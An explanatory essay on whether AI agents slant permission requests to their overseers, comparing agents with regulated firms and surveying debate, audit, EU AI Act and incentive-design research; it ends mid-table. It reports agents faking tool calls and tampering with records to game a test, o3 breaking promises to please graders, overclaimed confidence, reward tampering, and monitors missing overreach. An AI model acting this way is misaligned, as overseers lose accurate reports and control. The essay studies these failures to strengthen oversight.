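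Some agents have gone further and tried to deceive a scoring system. Smyth and colleagues report that in 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to game a test of their hacking ability. The agents expected the scorer to inspect their records, and some tried to tamper with those records. METR, an independent evaluator, found clear signs of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. Random error and a cheerful writing style are not plausible explanations for the faked calls.

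### How experiments could tell these explanations apart

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) developed a way to test whether a model's behavior depends on what it believes graders reward. They took saved versions of o3 from different points in its training, before any safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other on documents stating the reverse. Both copies then had to choose between finishing a coding task and keeping a promise to a supervisor.

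| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, which is strong evidence that the model had become more responsive to its estimate of what graders wanted. These versions never reached the public, and o3 is now an old model, so the percentages don't describe current products. But the comparison provides evidence about cause, which a count of false reports can't.

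Researchers could test permission requests the same way, by training one copy of a model to believe that graders reward getting approval and another to believe that graders reward full disclosure, then giving both the storage agent's job. If the copy that expected a reward for approval left out the closed office's accounts more often, random error and copied habits couldn't explain the difference, because both copies would share them.

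Even if researchers found no difference, training might still have left the model with a fixed habit of slanting requests that doesn't depend on any belief about graders. To check, they could compare the model before and after training on approvals, but they would also need a version trained on whether the approved actions turned out well. If slanted requests became more common only in the version trained on approvals, the approvals would be the likely cause. If the slant was there before any training on feedback, the model probably learned it from human writing.

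A simpler experiment could test whether an agent overlooks facts or omits them selectively. Researchers could hide two equally important and equally hard-to-find facts in the backups, one that favors deletion and one that counts against it. An agent that only overlooks things should leave out both about equally often. Researchers could also have the agent describe the same backups when it has nothing to request. If it leaves out the accounts just as often then, a general preference for short, upbeat reports explains the omission better than an effort to win approval.

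## How far do lessons from regulated firms apply to AI agents?

Researchers have not yet fully tested whether AI agents slant their requests for permission, so firms provide some of the best evidence of what applicants do when they know more than their overseers. An agent requesting permission is in a similar position to a firm applying to a regulator. But the agent has fewer ways to put pressure on its overseer, it makes far more requests, and its developer can test it in ways that no regulator can test a firm.

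### What carries over

The storage agent has read the backups and writes the request, much as a refinery knows its own finances and prepares its own petition. Both apply repeatedly to someone with little time to check. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) points out that a company choosing an agent may not know whether the agent can do a specialized task, and may struggle to tell afterwards whether it did the task well. Gardhouse and colleagues add that agents widen the knowledge gap between their suppliers and the companies using them. The storage manager may therefore know too little about both the agent and the backups.

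Repeated requests should help an overseer learn from earlier results, but an agent can still exploit the overseer's trust, as *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) shows. In the paper's model, a user can do a task alone, which always works but costs more, or pay an AI a fee to try it. The AI knows whether its chance of success is high or low, but can report either. It earns the fee even if it fails, and the user sees how well it performs only after hiring it. Some AIs always report honestly, while others report whatever earns the most in fees over time.

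Arghal and colleagues prove that a fee-seeking AI has no stable reason to be honest. Suppose the user believes every report, and an honest AI reports "high" when a task has a 90% chance of success. The fee-seeking AI can report "high" for a task it will probably fail and collect the fee. If it fails, the user assumes this was one of the 10% of "high" tasks that an honest AI would also fail, so the AI's reputation doesn't suffer.

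They also put a language model in the AI's role and told it its true chance of success. The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. By their calculation, this way of reporting eliminated 68% of what the user and the AI could have gained from delegation. About 71% of that loss would remain even if the user understood exactly how the model reported, because the reports lacked the information the user needed. The experiment gave the model a reason to exaggerate, so it doesn't show how often agents have such a reason in ordinary work.

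### What firms have and agents lack

Firms have profits, lobbyists and lawyers, and they can offer officials jobs or appeal a refusal. An agent ordinarily lacks these means of influence. In the refinery program, Congress lowered the threshold for an exemption and the courts overturned most of EPA's denials, but the storage agent can't challenge its manager's denials in court. The record of regulated firms therefore probably overstates the pressure an agent can apply, although an agent can repeat a request with almost no effort.

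The company behind an agent may have commercial interests that the agent lacks. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a developer who instructs a shopping agent to favor retailers that share revenue with the developer. The user never sees those instructions, and so may not realize that the recommendations serve the developer.

An agent is also harder to deter than a firm. After the 737 MAX crashes, prosecutors obtained an admission from Boeing and put one of its pilots on trial. Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper quoted in *Governing agentic AI* (2026), argues that nonhuman legal persons, from Roman associations to modern companies, have always acted through people whom the law can question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent sometimes has no identifiable person acting for it. Kolt adds that fines and prison deter people because they value money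 and freedom. Developers could build an agent that valued its own money, but this would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to control.

Kolt also observes that human agents often do harm through disloyalty, while AI agents often do it through incompetence. But an agent with no interests of its own can still act against its user's wishes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is told to resolve customer support tickets quickly and closes them without solving the problems. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) considers assistants that recommend more expensive products to users they infer are wealthy, and does not assume that the assistants have intentions.

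### What developers can do to an agent

A developer can copy an AI agent and have it file practice petitions to see what it leaves out, which EPA can't do with a refinery. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) models a person who can neither punish an AI nor restrict its options, but who can run the task as a simulation and prevent the AI from knowing whether it is in a test. An AI whose aims conflict with the person's then risks exposing itself whenever it acts on them.

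Chen and colleagues find that if the person commits to a testing plan in advance, enough tests can screen out such an AI, or discipline its behavior in real use, as reliably as the person wants. Suppose the storage agent slants one request in ten at random and the tester recognizes every slanted request. The agent's chance of getting through 50 tests undetected is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Screening still works if the AI has some clues about whether a task is real, but the tests would catch nothing if the AI could always recognize them and behaved well only during tests.

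Developers can also inspect an agent's internal workings and retrain it. The storage manager usually can't, and depends on the developer to do so.

Software can also block an agent's actions outright, whereas a refinery can break a rule and risk the fine. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) proposes using agency law as a list of harms to avoid, then preventing those harms through software design instead of incentives and penalties. Part of the solution uses APIs, the interfaces through which one program sends requests to another. If the storage provider's API accepts no deletion commands from the agent, the agent can't delete files through it. But blocking unauthorized deletions doesn't help if the agent has persuaded the manager to authorize the deletions it wants.

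### More requests and identical copies

The EPA received 42 petitions for 2018, while some of Anthropic's testers answered at least 50 permission prompts in one session. Kolt warns that agents' speed and scale will make them costly to monitor, and cites legal scholars who see a contradiction in relying on people to check systems built to outperform them. But if the company keeps records, having thousands of requests lets it look for patterns, such as a type of file that the agent never mentions.

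Many overseers may also be using copies of the same model. If 1,000 managers each deal with a different applicant, and each applicant has a 1% chance of habitually leaving out bad news, about ten managers will be affected. If they all use copies of one model that has a 1% chance of having this habit, the expected number is still ten, but there is a 99% chance that none are affected and a 1% chance that all are.

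If a storage manager asks a second copy of an agent to check the first, it may leave out the same information. Refineries also share an interest in exemptions, but ethanol producers have a reason to argue against them, and the storage manager has no similar opponent to consult. However, because the copies are identical, a developer who finds a bad habit may be able to correct it in all of them at once.

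### The overseer as a client

A regulator's job is to protect the public, whereas the storage manager assigned the agent's work and wants it finished. Refusing a request delays the manager's project, so the manager has a reason to approve it. But the manager's company bears the loss if the agent deletes the wrong files, while the harm from an official's bad exemption usually falls on others. In this respect, the manager is more like a client dealing with a lawyer or a builder.

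Agency law governs many of those relationships. Kolt cites the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US law, under which agents must make reasonable efforts to tell their clients facts the clients would want to know. A human archivist asking to delete the old backups would therefore have to mention the closed office's accounts. This duty is harder to apply to an AI because researchers can't yet reliably establish what an AI knows. Desai and Riedl argue that computer scientists' theory of agents lacks the legal duties of loyalty and avoiding conflicts of interest, and that developers should include these duties when they train AI systems to follow human values. Testers can judge an AI agent's requests by the duty of disclosure even if no court can punish the agent.

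*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI's objective with a contract, because people can't write either one to cover every situation. A worker paid to carry boxes will walk around a vase that the contract doesn't mention, because law and custom supply the missing term, but a robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock the vase over. Current language models have learned a great deal about such customs from human writing, but they don't always follow them, as DelegationBench results showed for requests for permission.

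An exemption changes the terms after work has started, like renegotiating a contract. Economists have found that someone who knows about a gap in a contract may keep quiet, because pointing it out would make the deal less valuable to them. The storage agent has the same reason not to mention the accounts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield thought it was less obvious that this kind of bargaining applied to machines, but noted that a robot expecting a person to rewrite its objective might withhold information to influence the change.

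They also suggest that an AI's willingness to ask for human input might indicate how closely its goals match the person's. But counting its questions would be a poor test, because the AI could ask often about harmless actions and carry out objectionable ones without asking.

An example from earlier research is closer to the storage agent than the refineries are. A garage that pays its mechanics for each completed repair gives them a reason to mislead customers about which repairs their cars need. The customer wants a working car but has to approve the work without being able to judge the engine. In such cases, it can be better to weaken the reward for what is easy to measure, such as repairs completed or storage costs saved.

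### Do economists' models apply to advanced AI?

Principal-agent economics studies how one party gets another to act on its behalf. Researchers disagree about whether it is useful for understanding AI systems much more capable than today's. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has described a future in which AI systems become so good at pursuing easily measured goals that people gradually lose control of society. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that this scenario doesn't fit what economists know about agents.

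An agency rent is the extra an agent can earn when others can't see everything it knows and does. Hanson expects these rents, and the client's losses, to grow roughly in line with the value of the work. If AI systems did twice as much for people, people would lose about twice as much to imperfect delegation but would still come out ahead. Economists usually model agents as perfectly rational but still generally find modest losses. Hanson doubts that a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers would be worse off with more capable ones.

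One objection is that these models can't show what happens as agents become smarter, because most of them assume both sides already reason perfectly. They also usually assume the client knows every action the agent could take, which rules out an AI that finds an action its overseer never considered. Economists have built very few models in which the agent reasons better than the client.

Most of the models also assume that courts will enforce any contract, which monarchs couldn't always rely on. Edward V of England was twelve when he became king in 1483, and within three months his protector had taken the throne as Richard III. Advisers have deposed adult rulers too, so the case is better evidence of the danger of weak institutions than of clever advisers.

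Defenders of the economic approach answer that people would stop using AI systems they couldn't hold to an agreement, but this assumes that people would notice in time and be able to stop. Another answer is that an AI's "contract" is the goal its designers give it, so no court has to enforce it. But designers routinely fail to specify the goal they intend, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue.

Hanson places the burden of proof on those who think AI is an exception. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) likewise argues that principal-agent theory suits AI agents because they can have hidden information and conflicting goals. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) recommends modeling AI systems as rational players, on the grounds that this description will become more accurate as they improve. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) objects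 that classic models, including Aghion and Tirole's, assume the overseer knows the agent's bias. Without knowing how closely the agent's interests match the company's, the storage manager can't work out what the agent's proposals are worth on average. Newer models drop some of the old assumptions, and Chen and colleagues' model doesn't rely on punishment.

Economists' reassuring results also depend on the overseer reasoning well. The manager in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model reasons without error, but Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. The economic models are therefore a better guide to where an agent has an advantage than to how much a real overseer will lose.

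### The three channels compared

| Channel | How close is the comparison with firms? | Differences that raise the risk | Differences that lower the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetry | Close. The applicant knows the subject and prepares the request. | There are too many requests to check closely, copies may leave out the same facts, and penalties don't deter the agent. | Developers can plant facts in tests and see whether the agent reports them. |
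| Framing | Moderate. Wording can sway both kinds of overseer, but an agent may learn its wording from training instead of choosing it to persuade. | Training can spread persuasive wording to every copy, and the overseer often wants to say yes. | Developers can test the same facts in different forms and retrain the agent, which has no lobbyists to repeat its message. |
| Agenda control | Close for the timing, size and order of requests, but weak for political pressure. | The agent can split, combine or repeat requests at almost no expense. | Software can block some options completely, and the agent has no right of appeal. |

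## Which approval procedures make undue influence harder?

An overseer who relies on the applicant's account can get evidence from other sources, hear from someone who opposes the request, or approve less at a time. Software can also check requests, and the law sometimes requires a person to stay in charge. The strongest evidence for any of these safeguards comes from factories in western India.

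### Evidence the applicant doesn't control

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could cause serious pollution must submit an audit every year. Under the original system, each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported bad news risked losing a client. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, although a proper one at a textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors had probably not taken all the measurements they reported. Under the rules already in place, dishonest auditors could lose their certificates, and a firm could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row.

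The economists worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 factories. About half stayed in the old system. For the others, the economists assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors earned more if their figures matched the colleges'.

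The clearest sign of false reporting was the number of readings just below the legal limit. For particulates, a form of air pollution, these were the shares of readings between 75% and 100% of the limit:

| System | Auditors' reports | Independent rechecks |
|---|---|---|
| Factory chooses and pays the auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Random assignment, central payment and rechecks | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the particulate limit, while the rechecks found that 59% exceeded it. Across all pollutants, the new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came from the new system rather than from better auditors.

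The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest factories cleaned up. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the fall at 28%. A few extremely high readings in the comparison group account for part of the fall, and the estimate drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the economists cap them. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Honest reports probably affected the worst polluters because the regulator punished those factories hardest. In the year before the study, it had cut off the power or water of about one factory in ten.

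Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as one package, so they can't tell how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay, which suggests the bonus helped. The package was also expensive, since the new fee was nearly double the old one and the rechecks cost extra.

Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees in 2015, and software now picks the auditor so that neither officials nor auditors can. But 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) reports that four years later the state had not introduced on-site rechecks. Officials examined the audit reports instead. Two other states considered similar schemes but made no changes.

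The storage manager could apply the same principle by not letting the agent choose the evidence. A separate program could compare the contents of old and new backups, and access logs would show which files the agent had opened. In the approval-screen experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people approved fewer unsafe requests when they saw the original instructions and a log of earlier steps. Someone still has to decide which records to show, because the manager couldn't tell from an access log that two backups hold the closed office's only accounts, but could see from a comparison of contents that no newer copy exists.

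Random rechecks are better at catching a habit than a single false report. Suppose each batch that the agent calls safe has a one-in-five chance of being opened by the manager. One wrongly described batch then escapes notice 80% of the time, but ten such batches all escape only about 11% of the time. The manager would have to check before the deletion, while the batches still exist.

### An opposing voice

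Good records don't help much unless someone examines what they imply. Ethanol producers contest refinery exemptions, but no similar group has a reason to oppose the storage agent's request. The manager could instead ask a second AI to argue against it.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether this kind of opposition helps. People chose between two statements about a technology that few of them knew much about, heard arguments, and chose again. One group questioned a single AI that argued for an assigned statement, whether true or false. Another read a debate between two copies of the same AI defending opposite statements. The researchers also used AI models as judges.

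| Judge | Arguments heard | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | One side | 51% | 49% |
| People | Both sides | 41% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | Both sides | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | One side | 84% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Both sides | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Both sides | 72% | 48% |

People improved only when they heard both sides, but the groups started from different levels, and 58% is not far above the 50% that guessing would produce. Debate corrected many mistakes but did not make people reliable. The AI judges showed no consistent gain. Claude Sonnet 4's drop after a debate could be due to chance, but the drop for Gemma, a much smaller model, is too large to be.

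Combining people's separate votes after a debate, and giving confident votes more weight, raised accuracy to 65%. Groups that discussed the debate before giving a final answer did no better than they had before the discussion. For an important exemption, a company might therefore have a few managers read both sides and vote independently, though this would multiply the time each request takes.

Earlier experiments also suggest that hearing from only one advocate is a problem. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), human judges in a 2023 experiment made many errors because the advocate had obscured the relevant evidence. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which stronger AI advocates won more agreement from judges, who became less accurate as a result. A more capable storage agent could therefore leave its manager worse off if the manager heard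 only from that agent.

Those experiments made the lone advocate defend a wrong answer half the time. An agent that chooses its own proposals may be right more often, so the comparison could exaggerate the benefit of an opponent. But *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) found that AI judges followed an advocate less readily when it faced an opponent, even if the advocate had chosen its own side.

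Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, also let the advocate choose which answer to defend. One AI solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle and argued for its solution. A critic then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In three of five model pairings, adding the critic cut the rate at which the judge accepted wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points. The judge rejected about as many correct solutions as it did without the critic.

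A critic's objections help only if they are well founded and the overseer checks them. The critic made no difference in the other two pairings, where it was no better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions and the judge often summarized the objections without checking them. One of these judges checked the solution itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one.

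A single objection may be enough, since almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement and later rounds of argument added nothing measurable. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second advocate didn't produce the same benefit. The critic was the same model as the advocate, so a second copy of the storage agent might find faults that the first left out, if someone asked it to look. It would also need access to the backups, because the request omitted the closed office's accounts. Elasky and colleagues used tasks with answers that a program could check, and didn't test whether the method works for less clear-cut decisions.

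Questioning by experts can partly substitute for an opponent. Panels of outside experts advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on whether to approve new drugs and medical devices. The panels hear presentations from the company and the agency's own researchers, then question both. In *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, Canen and Iaryczower (2024) studied 803 questions that these panels voted on between 2007 and 2020. They trained a program, using members' explanations of their votes, to estimate how strongly a presenter's words favored approval.

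Answers to members' questions were more informative than the prepared presentations and less favorable to the product. Canen and Iaryczower suggest that presenters have less control over the agenda once the questions start. FDA speakers also tended to provide more relevant information than the companies' speakers. The economists estimate that ending the question period would make a correct recommendation less likely, by more than 10 percentage points in eight of the 15 committees. They based this estimate on a model of how members learn and vote. They couldn't count the committees' actual mistakes because nobody has an independent list of which products deserved approval.

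Questioning is less useful when only the applicant answers. People in the debate experiment could question the lone AI advocate and still didn't improve. Committee members are specialists, and they can ask the FDA's researchers the same questions they ask the applicant. A storage manager who questions only the agent has neither advantage.

### Small, staged and temporary permissions

If an overseer can't judge a request well, granting a smaller permission at least limits the harm from a mistake. Utah took this approach in a pilot that began on October 5, 2026. In the pilot, an AI from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) reports that the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription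 for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the decisions after the AI has made them. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

A short list of permitted drugs protects patients even if the physician is inattentive, because an AI agent can't win approval for a drug that isn't on the list, however it words the request. Armstrong and Vickers's work on permission sets supports this kind of limit, even though it sometimes rules out a better treatment.

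The stages provide evidence before supervision loosens, but mainly about common mistakes. A serious mistake that the AI made with 3% of patients would have a 95% chance of occurring at least once among the first 100. A mistake it made with one patient in 1,000 would have a 90% chance of not occurring among the first 100 and a 61% chance of not occurring among the first 500.

The thresholds are also based on the number of patients, not the number of good decisions. If the physician approved prescriptions as routinely as many people approve permission prompts, the AI would reach the next stage with little evidence that its decisions were good. A program like this could test its reviewers by occasionally including a prescription they should refuse, much as Anthropic put a dangerous command into its testers' sessions.

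Reviewing decisions afterwards makes more sense for acne creams, which a patient can stop using, than for deleting backups. The storage manager could first make the deletions reversible by having the agent move old backups to a holding area for 90 days. The manager would approve each of the first 20 batches, then check a random sample of later ones before anything left the holding area. This would delay the savings by three months, which would cost about $9,000 for the existing backups, but it would give other employees time to notice that something was missing.

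A fixed scope and an expiry date limit how much a mistaken exemption can cover. The storage manager could exempt only the backups that exist today, and only for 30 days, instead of exempting every backup as it turns a year old.

Expiry also gives the applicant another chance to ask for permission, as refineries have each year. Renewal is a more useful check if the applicant must present new evidence and the permission ends automatically without it.

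Written criteria can keep these repeated decisions consistent if the overseer sets them before a request arrives. The manager might allow a deletion only if a separate program has found a newer copy with identical contents, the legal department has confirmed that no retention rule applies, and someone has successfully restored the newer copy. Such conditions are easier to agree to before anyone has offered to save $3,000 a month. Henry and Ottaviani's model also supports having the evaluator announce a standard in advance rather than adjust it as results come in. However, fixed criteria will block some harmless deletions and may miss a danger that nobody thought of.

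A manager under pressure to cut spending may not keep to a strict standard. Tai (2013), in *A Reverse Rationale for Reliance on Regulators*, gives a reason to let someone stricter decide. In Tai's model, an outside party such as a drug company chooses how much research to do, and a political leader can fully understand the results. If the leader decides, the company may stop once its evidence is just strong enough to win approval. A more skeptical agency demands better evidence, so the leader can gain by letting the agency decide or by refusing to hear from the company directly. Tai suggests this is one reason for Congress to leave drug approvals to the FDA.

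The earlier example of a test designed to win approval shows how large this effect could be. Suppose the manager, who approves any batch with at least a 0.5 chance of being safe, hands the decision to a records officer who requires 0.9. If the agent uses the test most likely to win approval in each case, about 97 of 100 decisions are correct when the officer decides, compared with 70 when the manager does, even by the manager's own standard.

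This depends on the agent being unable to take a refused request back to the manager. The officer can also be too strict. In Tai's model, research takes effort, and an applicant that faces too high a standard gives up on the research. Tai presents drug approval as a plausible application but doesn't test the model against data.

### Automated reviewers

An AI reviewer doesn't get tired, and in Anthropic's test one blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to testers. How easily an applicant's wording sways it depends partly on what it reads. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company removes the agent's explanations from the record before the reviewer sees it, so that the reviewer will "judge what the agent did, not what the agent said." The reviewer gets the user's messages and the commands the agent wants to run.

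Anthropic also tested a version that read the agent's messages and the results of its commands, but it was worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user had asked for. Anthropic thinks a shorter record is easier to read and gives the agent less opportunity to frame its actions. However, the shorter record leaves out some useful facts. If an agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, for example, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up.

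In tests that Anthropic published around the launch, the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The reviewer also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

These rates reflect a choice between safety and convenience. A quick filter examines each action that reaches the reviewer, and a slower check reconsiders the ones it flags. The filter alone would have missed only 6.6% of the 52 cases, but it would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic doesn't recommend the system as a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

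This kind of reviewer enforces the user's decisions without examining how the user reached them. If a slanted request persuades the storage manager to allow the deletion, the record still shows clear approval. To protect the manager's judgment, a reviewer would have to check the request before the manager reads it, which is harder than checking a command.

AI models have done poorly on some tasks that call for the kind of judgment needed to approve a plan. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) had models pick the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model matched the experts' choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (Sarah Wang, November 2026) reran the test with newer models and found that two scored near chance and one below it. The test is small and doesn't involve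 requests for permission.

AI reviewers may also favor AI work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI found that models doing research tasks preferred their own output to better work by people. A reviewer with this bias might prefer the storage agent's plan to a better one from an employee, especially if both ran on the same model. Epoch AI didn't test that situation.

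Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (December 2025) describes a shop experiment in which an AI chief executive ruled on requests from an AI shopkeeper. The chief executive refused more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Some of those approvals may have been good for business, so the ratio alone doesn't prove favoritism, but it does show that a second AI with the authority to refuse may still approve most requests.

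Using different models as reviewers may help. Carro and colleagues assembled panels of AI judges and instructed some of the judges to start from a false belief. After discussion, accuracy rose from 58% to 64% in panels of seven that mixed several models. In panels of seven copies of one model, it fell from 51% to 48%, a change that could be due to chance. Judges in the minority often switched to the majority's view whether or not it was correct. A company that wants several AI opinions on a request would therefore do better to collect them separately and from different models, though it would have to pay to run each one.

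### Legal duties of human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The Act classes many systems used in hiring, credit scoring, education and law enforcement as high-risk. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse its decisions, and stop it.

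Article 14 also addresses automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A high-risk system's design must help overseers stay aware of this tendency, particularly when the system provides information or recommendations for human decisions. Article 26 requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

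The EU postponed the start of these duties from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk. For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices and machinery, it moved the date from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act gives overseers the power to refuse, but it can't ensure they will recognize a bad request. Awareness of a risk may not be enough, since few people in Li and colleagues' experiment noticed a tampered assistant after a general warning. The article also doesn't require that overseers see evidence from a source other than the system, or that anyone recheck a share of their approvals. A supplier could therefore provide a stop button and clear instructions but still leave the overseer dependent on the agent's own summary.

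For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. There are some exceptions for police, border and asylum authorities. If each person missed one false match in five and their mistakes were unrelated, only 4% of false matches would get past both. The benefit would be much smaller if both relied on the same misleading image or summary, because they would tend to make the same mistakes.

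Most office and coding agents fall outside these rules because the Act generally classifies a system by what people use it for, not by how independently it acts. An agent that screens job applicants would usually be high-risk, but one that permanently deletes a company's old backups usually would not, so the company would have to choose its own approval procedure.

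## Can an agent be designed to gain nothing from influencing approvals?

Better approval procedures make undue influence harder, but the agent may still gain when it succeeds. In the running example, the storage agent's expected score was 6 + 4p, where p is the probability that the manager exempts the old backups from the impact penalty. Anything that raised p raised the score, whether it informed the manager or misled them. Researchers have proposed ways to score or train agents so that they gain nothing by raising p. But an agent with nothing to gain from the manager's decision may also have no reason to warn the manager about a bad one.

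### Scoring the agent as if the judgment were unaffected

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, start from a causal diagram, in which arrows run from each thing to whatever it affects. One chain of arrows for the storage agent is

request → manager's judgment → permission → reward

Another chain runs from the agent's work on the files to its reward without passing through the manager, because compressing logs lowers the bill whatever the manager thinks. An agent can have an incentive to control something only if that thing lies on a chain from the agent's action to its reward, as the manager's judgment does here. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines an agent as intentionally causing an outcome only if the outcome helps it earn reward, so an intended outcome must also lie on such a chain.

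Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call something "delicate" if it is easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for, as the manager's judgment is. They remove the agent's incentive to influence that judgment by changing how the designers calculate the score, so they don't have to define the right judgment. The designers choose a default action, such as sending a standard request form, and estimate what the manager would decide after receiving it. They then score whatever the agent does as if the manager had made that decision.

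Suppose the manager would grant the exemption 20% of the time after reading the standard form. Every request then scores 6 + 4 × 0.2 = 6.8. A slanted request still persuades the manager 70% of the time, but it also scores 6.8, so the agent no longer gains 2 points by sending it. The method also works against indirect influence. If the agent let the disks fill up so that a refusal would cause an outage, its score would still be based on the decision the manager would have made after reading the standard form. Unlike a penalty for changing the manager's mind, this method doesn't discourage honest requests.

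The paper tests the idea on an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point. A short path would earn 10, but a person is standing on it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. When the designers score every action as if the person were still on the path, the short path earns nothing, so the agent takes the long one. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short path. In the same way, the storage agent could still use an exemption that the manager granted for other reasons.

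An agent can still influence people when it has no incentive to. In a second test, a simulated system recommended articles to users who became more interested in whatever it showed them. When the researchers treated the users' preferences as delicate, those preferences drifted more slowly but still drifted, and the recommendations stayed about as accurate. Even random recommendations changed the preferences somewhat.

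The method is therefore safe only if the delicate thing is also "stable", meaning that an agent with no motive to change it is unlikely to do harm by accident. A manager's judgment may not be stable. If the storage agent has learned from human writing to make its summaries cheerful, it may keep leaving out the closed office's accounts even though it gains nothing from this.

The designers also need a good estimate of what the manager would have decided given the default request. In a simulation, they can rerun the decision with that request. Outside a simulation, they generally can't measure such effects by experiment once more than one step is involved, so they have to rely on assumptions. A company could approximate the manager's decision by showing the standard form to a second manager who never sees the agent's request. Someone must also decide what counts as delicate, which Farquhar,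 Carey and Everitt describe as a complicated ethical choice.

### Rating an action the agent didn't take

Developers can also protect the ratings they use to train an agent. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) considers an agent whose actions can distort the feedback on those same actions. One example is a personal assistant that learns to change its user's preferences to make the user easier to satisfy.

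In ordinary training, a person rates the action the agent carried out. In decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from its current range of behavior. It carries out one and asks for a rating of the other, and training uses only that rating. If the action it carried out distorts the rating, the distortion is as likely to benefit any other action as the one that caused it.

Suppose the storage agent can send the manager a plain report or a flattering one, and currently flatters half the time. On their merits, the manager would rate the plain report 5 and the flattering one 1, but receiving flattery adds 10 to the manager's next rating.

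| Report | Rating on its merits | Average rating in ordinary training | Average rating in decoupled approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Flattering | 1 | 11 | 6 |

Ordinary training teaches the agent to flatter. With decoupled approval, the manager's good mood adds an average of 5 points to both ratings, so the plain report still rates 4 points higher.

Uesato and colleagues prove that this holds generally when the distortion adds the same amount to every rating the person might give at that moment. In one version of their method, each training update is then the same on average as with undistorted ratings. In another, the agent's estimates eventually rank actions in the order the person truly prefers. The value of this guarantee depends on the person accurately judging an action's long-term consequences, which the researchers assume.

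A test of the method used a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The program stored the feedback for the agent as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could move.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 78% | 1.0 |
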